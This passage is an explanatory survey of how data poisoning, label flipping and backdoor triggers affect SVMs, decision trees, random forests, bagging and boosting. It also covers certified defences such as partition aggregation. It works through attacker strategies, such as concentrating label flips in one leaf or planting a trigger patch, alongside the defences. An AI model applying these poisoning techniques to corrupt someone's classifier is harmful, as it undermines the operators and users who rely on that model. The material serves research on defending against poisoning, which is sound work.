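On the straight-line data, the linear and Gaussian SVMs match each other in accuracy, both before the attack and after random label flips. But the most effective designed attack raises the Gaussian SVM's error to 16.4%, compared with 10.0% for the linear one. The Gaussian kernel's extra capacity made the SVM easier to poison here without improving its accuracy on clean data.

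Flipping the labels of the points farthest from the boundary roughly doubles the linear SVM's error but barely affects the Gaussian SVM. The Gaussian kernel is local, so each flipped label changes the scores only in a region far from where the classes meet.

The parabola data shows why the final error matters as well as the increase. The linear SVM hardly gets worse under attack, but it already misclassified a quarter of the inputs before the attack. The Gaussian SVM makes fewer errors than the linear SVM even after the strongest attack.

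Xiao and colleagues remark that their results somewhat contradict the advice to use bounded kernels. That advice concerns attackers who can make a feature as extreme as they like, whereas flipping a label doesn't change the features. The results and the advice are compatible in any case, because flipping a label amounts to removing one point and adding another, so the stability bound allows a change of 2C per flip. With C = 1, 20 flips allow a change of 40, far more than any attack needs.

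On five real datasets, with 500 training points each, the gap between the kernels mostly disappeared. With 20% of the labels flipped, the designed attacks raised the error to close to 50%, no better than guessing, while the simpler ones hardly reached 30%. Xiao and colleagues report that the two kernels generally behaved similarly, except that flipping the farthest points again worked well only against linear SVMs. They had tuned C and γ for clean accuracy on each dataset, and the Gaussian kernel ended up with a larger C every time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the kernel from that of regularisation.

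### Varying the settings under a backdoor attack

The clearest evidence on the settings themselves comes from a backdoor attack in *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2022). Cinà, Grosse and colleagues trained linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear models with a squared loss) and Gaussian SVMs to distinguish two kinds of image, such as 7s from 1s or aeroplanes from frogs. Each task had 1,500 training images and 500 test images. In the main experiments, the attacker added a trigger to 10% of the training images and gave each of them the label of the other class. For the digits, the trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the lower right corner.

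The experiments covered 10 values of λ for the linear models and 50 settings for the Gaussian SVM (10 values of λ combined with 5 of γ). A large λ means strong regularisation and has the same effect as a small C.

To measure how readily a model picks up the backdoor, Cinà and colleagues multiply the training loss on the poisoned images by a factor s and raise s from 0 to 1. At 0 the model ignores the poison, and at 1 it treats poisoned and clean images alike. Along the way they record L, the loss on test images that carry the trigger. The faster L falls, the faster the model learns the backdoor. Their summary measure is the slope at the start, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

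θ = −(2/π) · arctan(dL/ds), at s = 0.

A θ value near 0 means the model does not learn the backdoor, and a value near 1 means it learns the backdoor very quickly. The derivative comes from the influence formula, so an operator can compute θ for many settings without training a poisoned model for each one.

The Gaussian SVM stayed accurate on clean images and the trigger mostly failed in a range of settings with large λ and small γ. With a small λ or a large γ, the model learned both the clean task and the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues also trained Gaussian SVMs on the poisoned data across the whole grid of settings for two of the image collections, and found the same range.

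Their explanation is that learning a backdoor on top of the original task requires a more complicated function, and strong regularisation penalises that complexity too heavily for the model to learn the backdoor. They looked up the seven training images that most influenced a prediction. For high-capacity models, many of these images contained the trigger, while for low-capacity models none did.

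The safe region shrank when triggers were larger or more visible, and when a larger share of the training data was poisoned. Lowering γ also raised the loss on clean images, and Cinà and colleagues advise designers to regularise as much as possible while accepting a small loss of accuracy. An operator who tunes only for clean accuracy has no reason to choose settings in the safe region, since settings outside it do as well or slightly better.

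The paper is inconsistent about whether weak or strong regularisation makes linear models safer. One passage favours weak regularisation, but the learning curves and the general conclusion support strong regularisation. The one-point backdoor attack on linear SVMs also supports strong regularisation. Lowering C from 1 to 0.01, which strengthens regularisation, raises the length the poisoned point needs along an unused direction from 1 to 10.

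Neural networks followed the same pattern on a ten-class task. With 5% poison and 10 passes through the data, the trigger worked on 42% of test images for an 18-layer network and 72% for a 50-layer one. After 50 passes, which also increase capacity, the rates were 53% and 81%. All four networks classified at least 95% of clean images correctly.

### "Kernel model" is too coarse a category

Kernel SVMs fail in different ways depending on their kernel and settings. A cubic SVM with uncapped features is vulnerable to a single extreme point, while a Gaussian SVM with a large γ is vulnerable to small groups of ordinary-looking points. A Gaussian SVM with a small γ and a small C resists both better but loses some accuracy. If a comparison reports only that "the SVM" lost more accuracy than a random forest, the difference may therefore be due to the settings as much as the model family. To interpret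 the result, a reader needs to know the kernel, C and γ, and whether the experimenters tuned them on clean or poisoned data.

Low capacity does not explain the random forest's results, because the trees in a forest usually have very high capacity, enough to give a poisoned point a leaf of its own. If capacity determined how easily a model could be poisoned, forests would be among the easiest classifiers to poison.

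## Why does a poisoned point stay local in a decision tree?

A poisoned point has mostly local effects in a decision tree because the tree has no shared weights for it to change. Training splits the points into smaller and smaller groups and chooses each split by counting labels, so a point matters only in the groups it falls into. In a small group, a single point can decide the tree's prediction. If poison changes a split near the top of the tree, it can still affect predictions for many inputs.

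### Extreme values have no extra pull

To find the purest split, the training algorithm counts the positive and negative labels on each side of every candidate threshold and averages the two groups' impurities, weighted by group size. A point's feature values determine only which side it falls on.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, five poisoned points labelled negative moved a nearest-mean classifier's boundary about five times as far when they were at x = 20 as when they were at x = 3. Suppose the 100 clean negatives lie between −2 and 0 and the 100 clean positives between 0 and 2. A tree's first split is at about 0 whether the poisoned points are at 3 or 20, with the 100 clean negatives on the left and the 100 positives and 5 poisoned points on the right.

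A second split then separates the poison from the positives. Many implementations put the threshold halfway between neighbouring values, so it is 2.5 if the poison is at 3 and 11 if the poison is at 20. The tree classifies later inputs above that threshold as negative. The more extreme poison does less harm here because fewer legitimate inputs exceed 11 than exceed 2.5.

Trees that draw thresholds at random lose this protection. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) uses random thresholds in the upper layers of some trees, drawing each one uniformly between the feature's smallest and largest values. If a feature normally runs from 0 to 4, one poisoned point at 400 would put 99% of the draws outside the useful range.

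### How many flips change a split?

Suppose a node holds 100 points, half of them positive, and the algorithm has two candidate splits. Split A puts 45 positives and 5 negatives on the left, and split B puts 40 positives and 10 negatives there. Each puts the reverse on the right. An attacker then flips six positive labels on A's left side. Whether the algorithm still chooses A depends on where B puts those six points.

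| Labels flipped | Impurity of A | Impurity of B | Chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.32 | A |
| Six, on B's left | 0.26 | 0.38 | A |
| Six, on B's right | 0.26 | 0.23 | B |

In the second row, the flips make both splits look worse. In the third row, the six flipped points are positives that B had put among the negatives, so relabelling them turns six of B's mistakes into correct answers. Five such flips would tie the two splits at 0.25, so six is the minimum.

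Six random flips would almost never make B win outright, because all six would have to hit points that A puts on the correct side and B on the wrong side. There are at most 20 such points, so the chance is at most about 1 in 30,000.

With the same proportions in a node of 10,000 points, the attacker needs 501 well-placed flips, still about 5% of the data. But real data has far more than two candidate splits, and the second-best split may be much closer to the best. Switching to a neighbouring threshold on the same feature affects few inputs, but switching to a different feature can rearrange everything below the node.

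### From the root to the leaves

A training point passes through one node at each level of the tree and doesn't affect the splits at other nodes. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, use this to speed up an attack that searches for damaging label flips. They point out that one flip is unlikely to change the root's split, which depends on all the training data, but is more likely to change a split further down. In their example, the root sends 400 of 1,000 points to the left. If a flip among those 400 changes only the next split on that side, the right side of the tree stays the same.

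In a small node, one label can greatly change a split's information gain, which is the reduction in entropy (another measure of impurity). In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, the best split has a gain of 0.16. Flipping one label changes the gain to 0.05, 0.07, 0.31 or 0.44, depending on the point's label and which side of the split it is on.

Brophy and Lowd provide indirect evidence of how local these effects are by deleting points instead of adding them. Their forest stores label counts at each node. After a deletion, it rebuilds only the subtrees whose best split has changed, which gives a result equivalent to retraining without the point. With ordinary splits throughout, deleting a random point was on average 257 times as fast as retraining from scratch across 14 datasets. When they instead deleted whichever of 1,000 candidate points forced the most rebuilding, it was still 52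 times as fast. Even a point that forces a lot of rebuilding therefore tends to leave most of the forest unchanged, although the point that forces the most rebuilding is not necessarily the one that does the most harm.

A leaf with three spam messages and two legitimate ones predicts spam. If an attacker flips one of the spam labels, the leaf predicts legitimate instead. This changes the prediction for every later message that reaches the leaf, even those that don't closely resemble the poisoned one. A path with five tests checks at most five features, so messages in the same leaf can differ in thousands of other words.

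Small changes do not always stay local. The review *Boosted decision trees* (2022) warns that a slightly different training sample can produce a drastically different tree. This may happen when a split near the top changes.

Much of this instability comes from the splits rather than the votes within leaves. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (Cavus, 2026) examines how a tree's predicted probabilities vary when chance partly determines the training labels. In a fixed leaf with n points and a true positive share p, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). The rest of the variance comes from differences in the tree's structure. On three banking datasets, this structural part was 7 to 15 times as large as the leaf part. On one of them, a set of home-equity loans, the structural part corresponds to a typical shift of about 10 percentage points in the predicted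 probability.

According to *Boosted decision trees*, such different trees perform about equally well when the training sample is large. An operator who monitors only overall accuracy could therefore miss many changed predictions.

### Why random label noise does little harm

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, prove that symmetric noise does not change which split is best, if the sample is large enough. Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability η, regardless of the point's class or features. In a large group with a positive share of p, the share after noise is

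p(1 − 2η) + η.

Substituting this into the Gini formula turns the impurity 2p(1 − p) into

(1 − 2η)² · 2p(1 − p) + 2η(1 − η).

The last term is the same for every group, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the impurity after a split from the impurity before it. Noise therefore multiplies every split's gain by (1 − 2η)² and leaves the ranking of splits unchanged.

In the 100-point example, the impurity before splitting is 0.5, so A has a gain of 0.32 and B a gain of 0.18. In a large sample with the same proportions and 20% noise, the gains fall to about 0.12 and 0.06. A is still ahead, but by less, so chance could more easily reverse the order in a small node.

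The majority in a leaf also survives in large samples, because noise multiplies its lead by 1 − 2η. If the clean lead is ρ, the majority holds with probability at least 1 − δ when the leaf has at least

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / (ρ²(1 − 2η)²)

points. For a leaf that is 80% spam (ρ = 0.6) and a failure probability of 5%, this gives 47 points with 20% noise and about 416 with 40%. Ghosh and colleagues describe these bounds as loose, so fewer points may do in practice.

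The experiments fit the theory fairly well. On an artificial checkerboard dataset, leaves of at least 50 points seemed to be enough to make a tree robust to 30% noise, but trees with very small leaves were not robust even with 20,000 training points. On a real spam dataset, again with at least 50 points per leaf, a single tree's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 87.4% with 20% noise and to 79.6% with 40%. The noise was random and was added in one batch.

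The proof covers Gini impurity but not entropy. Ghosh and colleagues give an example where 40% noise reverses the entropy ranking of two splits, though the best split stayed the same in many simulations.

Uneven label noise is a bigger problem than symmetric noise. Suppose a leaf holds 60 spam messages and 40 legitimate ones. Symmetric noise of 20% leaves about 56 spam labels, still a majority. If 20% of the spam labels flip and none of the legitimate ones do, only 48 of the 100 labels are spam, and the prediction changes. A spammer who can mislabel only their own messages produces uneven noise.

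Ghosh and colleagues also flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 20% in the other, and the trees remained at least 97% accurate on four artificial datasets. The classes in these datasets do not overlap, so most leaves contain points of only one true class. In such a leaf, the true class keeps its majority in large samples as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong, but this is not guaranteed when classes overlap.

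An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can concentrate the flips in a single leaf. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 26 label flips are enough to change the prediction of a leaf with 50 spam messages, if the splits above it stay the same. That is 0.26% of the training data, and the same number of random flips would hardly matter.

### Depth and minimum leaf size

The operator can limit a tree's capacity by setting a maximum depth or a minimum number of training points per leaf. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves. With 10,000 training points, a tree of depth 5 averages at least 312 points per leaf, while one of depth 12 may average only two or three.

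A minimum leaf size stops a lone poisoned point from getting its own leaf. It also raises the number of label flips needed to change an answer. One flip is enough in a leaf with a three-to-two spam majority, but a leaf with a 30-to-20 majority needs six. However, larger leaves cover more inputs, so a successful attack affects more of them, and the tree loses legitimate detail. In one of Cavus's experiments, the variation within leaves fell sharply as the minimum leaf size grew, but the error in the predicted probabilities rose steadily.

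Stability theory seems to favour the opposite choice. In *Stability of decision trees and logistic regression*, Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019) conclude that deeper, balanced trees are more stable, with the effect of one training point shrinking in proportion to 1/v for a tree with v leaves, and that a tree with a single split is the least stable. But their measure averages the effect over all inputs, so it can be small even when one point easily changes the answer in a small leaf, which few inputs reach. Their comparison of a leaf to a set of nearest neighbours also omits the changes in splits that dominate in Cavus's results.

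The two findings are compatible because a deep tree keeps the damage local but also makes it easy to cause, as does a Gaussian kernel with a large γ.

The impurity measure can also limit a tree's growth. Wilton and Ye (2023), in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*, study misclassification impurity, the share of a node's labels outside the majority class. With this measure, a node stops splitting when no split would give either side a different majority class. With Gini impurity or entropy, it stops only when every possible split leaves both sides with the same label proportions as the whole node. With either of these, a tree that has no other limits may keep splitting until it has isolated the mislabelled points. Stopping early helped under heavy noise but sometimes made the tree too simple under light noise, so an operator who does not know how much poison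 to expect has no obvious best choice.

### Proving that a prediction cannot change

For small trees, it is sometimes possible to prove that no attack within a given budget could change a particular prediction. Training a tree on every possible poisoned dataset is infeasible, since there are more than 10²³ ways to flip 10 labels out of 1,000. The tool Antidote instead tracks ranges of possible label counts. It originally covered only attackers who add points. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended it to label flips, missing data and combinations of these.

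The method works roughly as follows for a tree with one split.

1. For each candidate split, compute the lowest and highest impurity that the permitted changes could produce.
2. Keep every split that could turn out to be the best.
3. For each remaining split, find the side on which the input falls and compute the range of possible label shares there.
4. If the same class has the majority in every case, the prediction is proved safe.

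With up to six flips anywhere, either split A or split B from the earlier example could be chosen, so the method keeps both. For an input on the left of both splits, the positive share is at least 39 out of 50 under A and at least 34 out of 50 under B. Both predict positive, so the method proves the prediction safe. For an input on A's left and B's right, A still predicts positive, but B has at most 16 positives out of 50 and predicts negative. The method cannot prove this prediction safe because the two splits disagree.

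A failed proof does not always mean an attack exists, because the ranges can include combinations that no real dataset would produce. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Meyer and colleagues could prove safe when an attacker can flip a given share of the training labels. COMPAS is a dataset for predicting reoffending.

| Dataset | Training points | Tree depth | 0.1% flipped | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
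|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 1,262 | 1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| Adult (income) | 32,561 | 2 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | Out of memory |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 1 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |

Safety was easier to prove against added points than against flips, which count as two changes each. With a budget of 0.4% on COMPAS, the tool proved 45.3% of predictions safe against added points and 20.6% safe against flips.

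Meyer and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ because some have a cleaner top split. The impurity after that split, on their scale, is 0.30 for Adult, 0.35 for drug consumption and 0.45 for COMPAS. These values fit the poor result for COMPAS but not the order of the other two datasets, which the extra level in the Adult tree may also affect.

Safety also varied between groups within a dataset. When an attacker could flip up to 0.4% of the COMPAS labels, the tool proved 50.4% of predictions safe for white women and none for Black people. The top split separated the labels less cleanly for Black people, and a random search also found more predictions that actually changed in that group. An average over all inputs can therefore hide a group that is much easier to attack.

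These guarantees hold for any attacker within the budget, including one who knows the training data and the algorithm. But they cover only trees with one or two levels of splits, and even for those, some tests ran out of memory at 96 gigabytes. The trees in an ordinary random forest are usually much deeper.

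## What does averaging over many trees add, and why does boosting differ?

Averaging over many trees makes the effect of an isolated poisoned point smaller and more local, but most of the trees still train on poisoned data. Majority voting among the trees gives a proven guarantee only when each tree trains on a small or separate part of the data, which is not how an ordinary random forest works. Boosting, the other common way to combine trees, gives extra weight to points that earlier trees got wrong, which can include the attacker's points.

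### Most trees see the poison

The usual argument for forests, that the other trees outvote the corrupted ones, works best when trees make their mistakes independently. If 101 independent trees each had a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. But the trees in a forest share much of their training data, so the same poison can cause many of them to make the same mistakes.

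Each tree in an ordinary forest trains on a bootstrap sample of n random draws, with replacement, from the n training points. The sample misses a given point with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.37, so any one poisoned point reaches about 63% of the trees.

If r of the n training points are poisoned and each tree is trained on k points drawn with replacement, the probability that a tree's sample contains no poisoned points is (1 − r/n)ᵏ. The table shows this probability for n = 10,000.

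| Draws per tree | Chance of missing one given poisoned point | Chance of missing all of 10 poisoned points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (full bootstrap) | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With full bootstraps, practically every tree trains on some of the poison, and the average tree trains on 6.3 of the 10 poisoned points. For half the trees to train on none of them, each tree could use at most 692 draws.

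*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) illustrates the usual argument with three models, two of them trained without the poisoned point. This example matches the paper's main experiments, which used subsamples of 30 or 500 draws from training sets of at least 50,000 images, but it does not match an ordinary forest.

A tree that has seen the poison may still vote correctly, of course, because most poisoned points have only local effects.

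### How a vote shrinks the damage

*Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) shows why averaging helps against scattered errors. In one example, 20 training points lie on a 20 × 20 grid, each in its own row and column. The correct class is positive everywhere, but five of the points are labeled negative.

A tree that fits every label by splitting only on the horizontal feature gets five whole columns wrong, or 25% of the square. One that splits only on the vertical feature gets five whole rows wrong. The two trees are both wrong in only the 25 of 400 cells where a bad column crosses a bad row, or 6.25%. Any classifier that fits every label gets at least five cells wrong, or 1.25%.

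The trees in a real forest use both features and different samples, so their wrong strips lie in different places and the vote removes most of them. Wyner and colleagues tested this with 400 training points, 80 of them mislabelled at random. A forest of 500 trees classified 94% of the square correctly, compared with 79% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. In a second test, the correct class depended on whether a point lay inside a circle, and 10% of labels were wrong. The lowest possible error rate was 10%; the forest had about 13%, a single pruned tree 18% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 20%.

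The forest still gives the wrong answer at the mislabelled points, because each one is in most of the trees' samples and a fully grown tree fits every point in its sample. So a spammer who gets a message into the training set labelled as legitimate can usually send the same message again and have it accepted, unless the training set also contains correctly labelled copies.

An attacker also has no reason to scatter the mislabelled points. If the five points were neighbours, the strips that different trees misclassify would overlap around them, and voting would remove much less of the error.

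Random forests add a second source of variety by considering only a random subset of the features at each split. If poison makes one feature look more useful than it is, nearly every tree might split on it first under plain bagging. When only 10 of 100 features are available at each split, only about a tenth of the trees can split on it first. This helps less when the attacker plants copies of a complete message, because those affect many features at once.

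### Bagging evens out influence

Grandvalet (2004), in *Bagging Equalizes Influence*, measured how resampling changes a point's leverage, which is how far the fitted value at that point moves when its target value changes by one unit. In one experiment, a smooth curve had a leverage of 0.97 at an isolated outlier, so it passed almost exactly through that point. Bagging cut the leverage to roughly 63% of its original value, because the outlier was missing from 37% of the samples and had no influence on the curves fitted to them.

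Two outliers next to each other kept about 86% of their joint leverage, because only 14% of the samples missed both. By the same reasoning, a group of m similar points keeps about 1 − e⁻ᵐ of its joint leverage, which is 95% for three points and 99% for five. Bagging therefore does little against an attacker who sends several copies of each poisoned message.

The protection comes mainly from leaving points out. When Grandvalet swapped each bootstrap sample for a random 63% of the points, drawn without replacement, the results were nearly identical. When he kept the bootstrap but gave every missing point a small weight, much of the effect disappeared.

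Bagging evens out influence partly by giving more of it to points that had little, which can make a robust method worse. The median of 20 numbers depends only on the middle two, and bagging spreads some of their weight to their neighbours. The bagged median had a slightly lower variance than the plain one when 20% of the numbers came from a much wider distribution (0.102 against 0.109), but a higher variance when 70% did (1.54 against 1.12).

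Bagging doesn't change the mean, because every point already has equal weight. In the earlier nearest-mean classifier example, where poison moved the boundary to 0.5, averaging over resampled versions would leave the boundary about there. Averaging helps trees more because a single tree can depend heavily on a few points. However, Grandvalet's experiments covered regression and simple estimates, so they explain how bagging works but don't measure how well a forest resists poison.

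Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove a limit that holds for any data and any model with outputs between 0 and 1. Let p be the chance that a sample includes a given point. If the ensemble averages over an unlimited number of models, the number of training points whose removal would change a given prediction by more than ε is at most about

p / (4(1 − p)ε²).

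For a full bootstrap, p/(4(1 − p)) is 0.43. In a training set of 10,000, at most 42 points can each change the average vote on a given input by more than 0.1.

The limit caps the sum of the squares of all the points' effects at about 0.43, but a single point can account for nearly all of that sum. Soloff and colleagues show that removing one point can change the average by as much as p, or 0.63, if the models memorise their training data (0.63² is 0.40). The errors at mislabelled points in tests by Wyner and colleagues suggest that fully grown trees come close to memorising. A random error is unlikely to be one of the few influential points, but an attacker can look for them.

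The limit is also looser for a real forest than for one with infinitely many trees. Closing that gap would take about as many trees as training points, which Soloff and colleagues call typically unrealistic. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the result from one point to any number of points, but again only for typical data, not points chosen by an attacker.

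Bagging can stabilise other models too. In a simulation with 500 training points and 200 features, Soloff and colleagues averaged logistic regressions trained on random halves of the data. Removing a training point usually changed the averaged prediction far less than it changed the prediction of a single logistic regression. Part of a forest's advantage over a linear model may therefore come from averaging, which an operator could also apply to the linear model.

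In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) argued that poisoned points are a kind of outlier, so a method that limits the influence of outliers should also limit the influence of poison. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and on a system that detects attacks on websites, and described the preliminary results as very promising. They also noted earlier findings that bagging handles outliers better if it draws the most extreme points less often. Their outlier argument is weaker for poisoned points that cluster among ordinary data.

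### When the vote is a guarantee

The vote margin gives a proven guarantee against poisoning if each poisoned point can affect only one model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) meets this condition.

1. A hash function, which turns each training point into a number, assigns the point to one of k separate parts.
2. The operator trains one model on each part.
3. The models vote on each new input.

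The hash depends only on the point, so adding a new point changes only one part. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. If training the trees involves random choices, the operator can fix the random seed.

Each inserted point then changes at most one vote. A changed vote takes one from the winner and can give one to the runner-up, so the gap shrinks by at most two. Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31 that a message is spam. If 19 of the spam votes switch, spam still wins 51 to 50, but if 20 switch, it loses 50 to 51. Inserting 19 points therefore cannot change the answer, whatever their features and labels, but inserting 20 might.

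Altering an existing point counts as a removal and an insertion, which may affect two parts, so the same vote tolerates only nine altered points. If the attacker can change only labels, and the assignment to parts ignores labels, the vote tolerates 19 again.

More parts mean more votes for the attacker to overturn, but each model has less data to learn from. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results with neural networks. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images were still provably classified correctly.

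| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
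| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

On the digits, 20 images per part are enough for a useful vote, although a single model is wrong half the time. On the photos, splitting the data further lowers both accuracy and the guarantee. The method therefore suits tasks that a model can learn from little data. Even the best guarantee in the table covers less than 1% of the training set.

Jia and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for models trained on random subsamples, which may overlap. Suppose an attacker inserts r points into a clean set of n. A model trained on k draws misses all of them with probability

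q = (n/(n + r))ᵏ,

and such models vote just as they would have without the attack. In the worst case, every other model votes for the runner-up. If the vote margin without poison is Δ, the winner stays ahead as long as qΔ > 1 − q, which means

r < n((1 + Δ)^(1/k) − 1).

A vote of 70 to 31 has a margin of 0.39. With 10,000 training points and a very large number of models voting in that proportion, the guarantee covers 32 inserted points at 100 draws per model and 3 at 1,000 draws. At 10,000 draws the formula gives r < 0.33, so the guarantee does not cover a single inserted point. A unanimous vote (Δ = 1) would raise the limit only to 0.69, which is still less than one point.

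An ordinary forest therefore has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, where 100 trees voted 80 to 20, an attacker had to change 31 votes. A single poisoned point is in the samples of about 63 trees, so the voting rule alone doesn't prevent it from changing 31 votes.

The formula assumes that poison changes the vote of every model that sees it, and Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on the formula without knowing how the models learn. Most poisoned points will not change the vote of every tree that sees them, for the same reasons that their effects are local. A forest may therefore resist poison well in practice, but we can't prove that it does from the number of votes.

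Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 neural networks on 100 draws each from a set of 60,000 digit images. The networks' combined vote was provably correct on 91.1% of the test images, even if an attacker changed any 100 of the training images. The proof has a small chance of error because it estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models. Larger subsamples gave higher accuracy without poison, but made the guaranteed accuracy fall faster as poison increased. An operator can make the same trade-off with a forest by reducing the number of draws per tree.

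*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that guarantees of this kind also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the ensemble if it were trained on clean data. The operator has to compute the guarantee for the input containing the trigger, but usually does not know the trigger in advance.

These guarantees treat each input separately, as though the attacker could choose every poisoned point to target that input. An attacker who wants to cause many errors must use the same poisoned points for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute the largest number of predictions that can change at once and derive an upper limit on how much poison ordinary bagging can tolerate. They also propose replacing the random subsamples with deterministic, hash-based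 ones, which controls how many models each poisoned point can affect.

### Tighter guarantees since 2022

Researchers have since tried to give each model more data without losing the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each part of the data in several models, in a fixed pattern, and can prove more predictions safe than the original method. There may be little room to improve on partitioning beyond a constant factor. If a model needs m examples to learn a task, N examples provide at most N/m useful parts, and the vote tolerates at most about half that number of poisoned points. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general upper limit on robustness for defences that make no further assumptions about the data. Partitioning would come within a constant factor of this limit if its models were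 as data-efficient as possible.

The original guarantee assumes that a single changed label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates, for each model, the smallest number of label flips that would change its vote to each other class. It then finds the set of changed votes that would overturn the result with the fewest label flips in total.

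In the 70-to-31 example, suppose it takes at least three label flips to change each model's vote. Changing 20 votes then takes at least 60 flips, so the ensemble withstands 59 instead of 19. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, this method with 10 parts guaranteed safety against up to 26.5% more label flips than the older method with 1,000 parts. An operator may therefore not need to split the data into tiny parts, at least if label flipping is the only threat.

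The calculation requires a number describing how each model responds to flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mainly used extremely wide neural networks, for which they can compute this number exactly, and also tried smaller networks and a linear classifier. The operator of a forest would need the number for each tree, but the single-tree proofs described in the last section cover only one or two levels of splits.

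*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (November 2026) extends partitioning to data whose points depend on one another, such as the nodes of a network. The extension requires that changing one item not move any other item to a different part. A fraud detector that computes features from a customer's links to other accounts could easily violate this, because one false account would change the features of many real ones.

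### Boosting concentrates on mistakes

Boosting also combines many trees, but trains them in sequence so that each one corrects the errors of those before it. AdaBoost, the best-known early version, starts by giving every training point the same weight. If a tree has a weighted error rate of e, it multiplies the weight of each point that tree misclassified by (1 − e)/e before training the next tree.

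Suppose 10 of 10,000 training messages have the wrong label, and the first tree predicts the true class of every message. It disagrees with the given label on those 10, so e is 0.001 and their weights rise by a factor of 999. Their total weight is now 9,990, the same as that of all the correctly labelled messages combined. In a bagged tree's training sample, they would make up about 0.1% of the messages.

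The update always gives half the total weight to the messages the last tree misclassified. A real first tree would also misclassify some correctly labelled messages, which would share that half with the poisoned ones. But the example shows how boosting can increase the weight of a small amount of poison, which bagging would leave roughly unchanged.

Tests with random label noise fit this account. Grandvalet cites comparisons by Dietterich (2000) and by Maclin and Opitz (1997) in which boosting often had lower error than bagging overall, but bagging did better with substantial noise.

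Many boosting algorithms minimise a sum of losses φ(y·F(x)), where F(x) is the weighted vote and φ is a convex function that falls as the vote becomes more correct. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove that choosing a φ that weights examples more gently does not solve the problem. For any convex φ of this kind, and any rate of random label noise between 0 and one half, there is a simple dataset that the algorithm can learn perfectly without noise, but on which it misclassifies half the examples with noise. Neither stopping early nor limiting the total size of the voting weights prevents this.

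Their dataset has four examples with two features, and the correct label for all four is "positive". One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number. The base classifiers are the two features themselves, so the vote is F(x) = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. Any rule that uses only the first feature, with a positive weight, classifies all four correctly.

With γ = 0.02, 10% noise and the logistic loss, the points near the origin need large weights to get a confident score. But a large α₁ produces a large loss whenever the point at (1, 0) appears with a negative label. Raising α₂ carries a smaller penalty and improves the score at (γ, 5γ). The minimum is at about α₁ = 2.5 and α₂ = 9.3, which gives the two examples at (γ, −γ) a score of −0.14, so both are misclassified.

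*The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the losses of AdaBoost and LogitBoost, a version that uses the logistic loss, among those the theorem covers. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) describes LogitBoost as less sensitive to noise than AdaBoost but still vulnerable at high levels. Its experiments favour BrownBoost, which the theorem does not cover because BrownBoost's loss is not convex.

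The vote in this example is a linear model, so the theorem does not cover all boosting, though it is sometimes read that way. Logistic regression without a constant term would minimise the same loss and make the same two errors. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, conclude that the linear model causes the failure. They prove that a boosting algorithm with a convex loss learns the best possible prediction on the same data, whatever the noise level, if it builds decision trees instead. A tree can separate the three locations and predict the majority label at each, which is the right one because 90% of the labels there are correct.

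However, Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data covers every possible input, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones for each input. In a spam filter's training data, a poisoned message may be the only one of its kind. Their result shows that Long and Servedio's theorem does not imply that boosted trees must fail, but it does not show how these trees classify new messages that resemble the poisoned ones.

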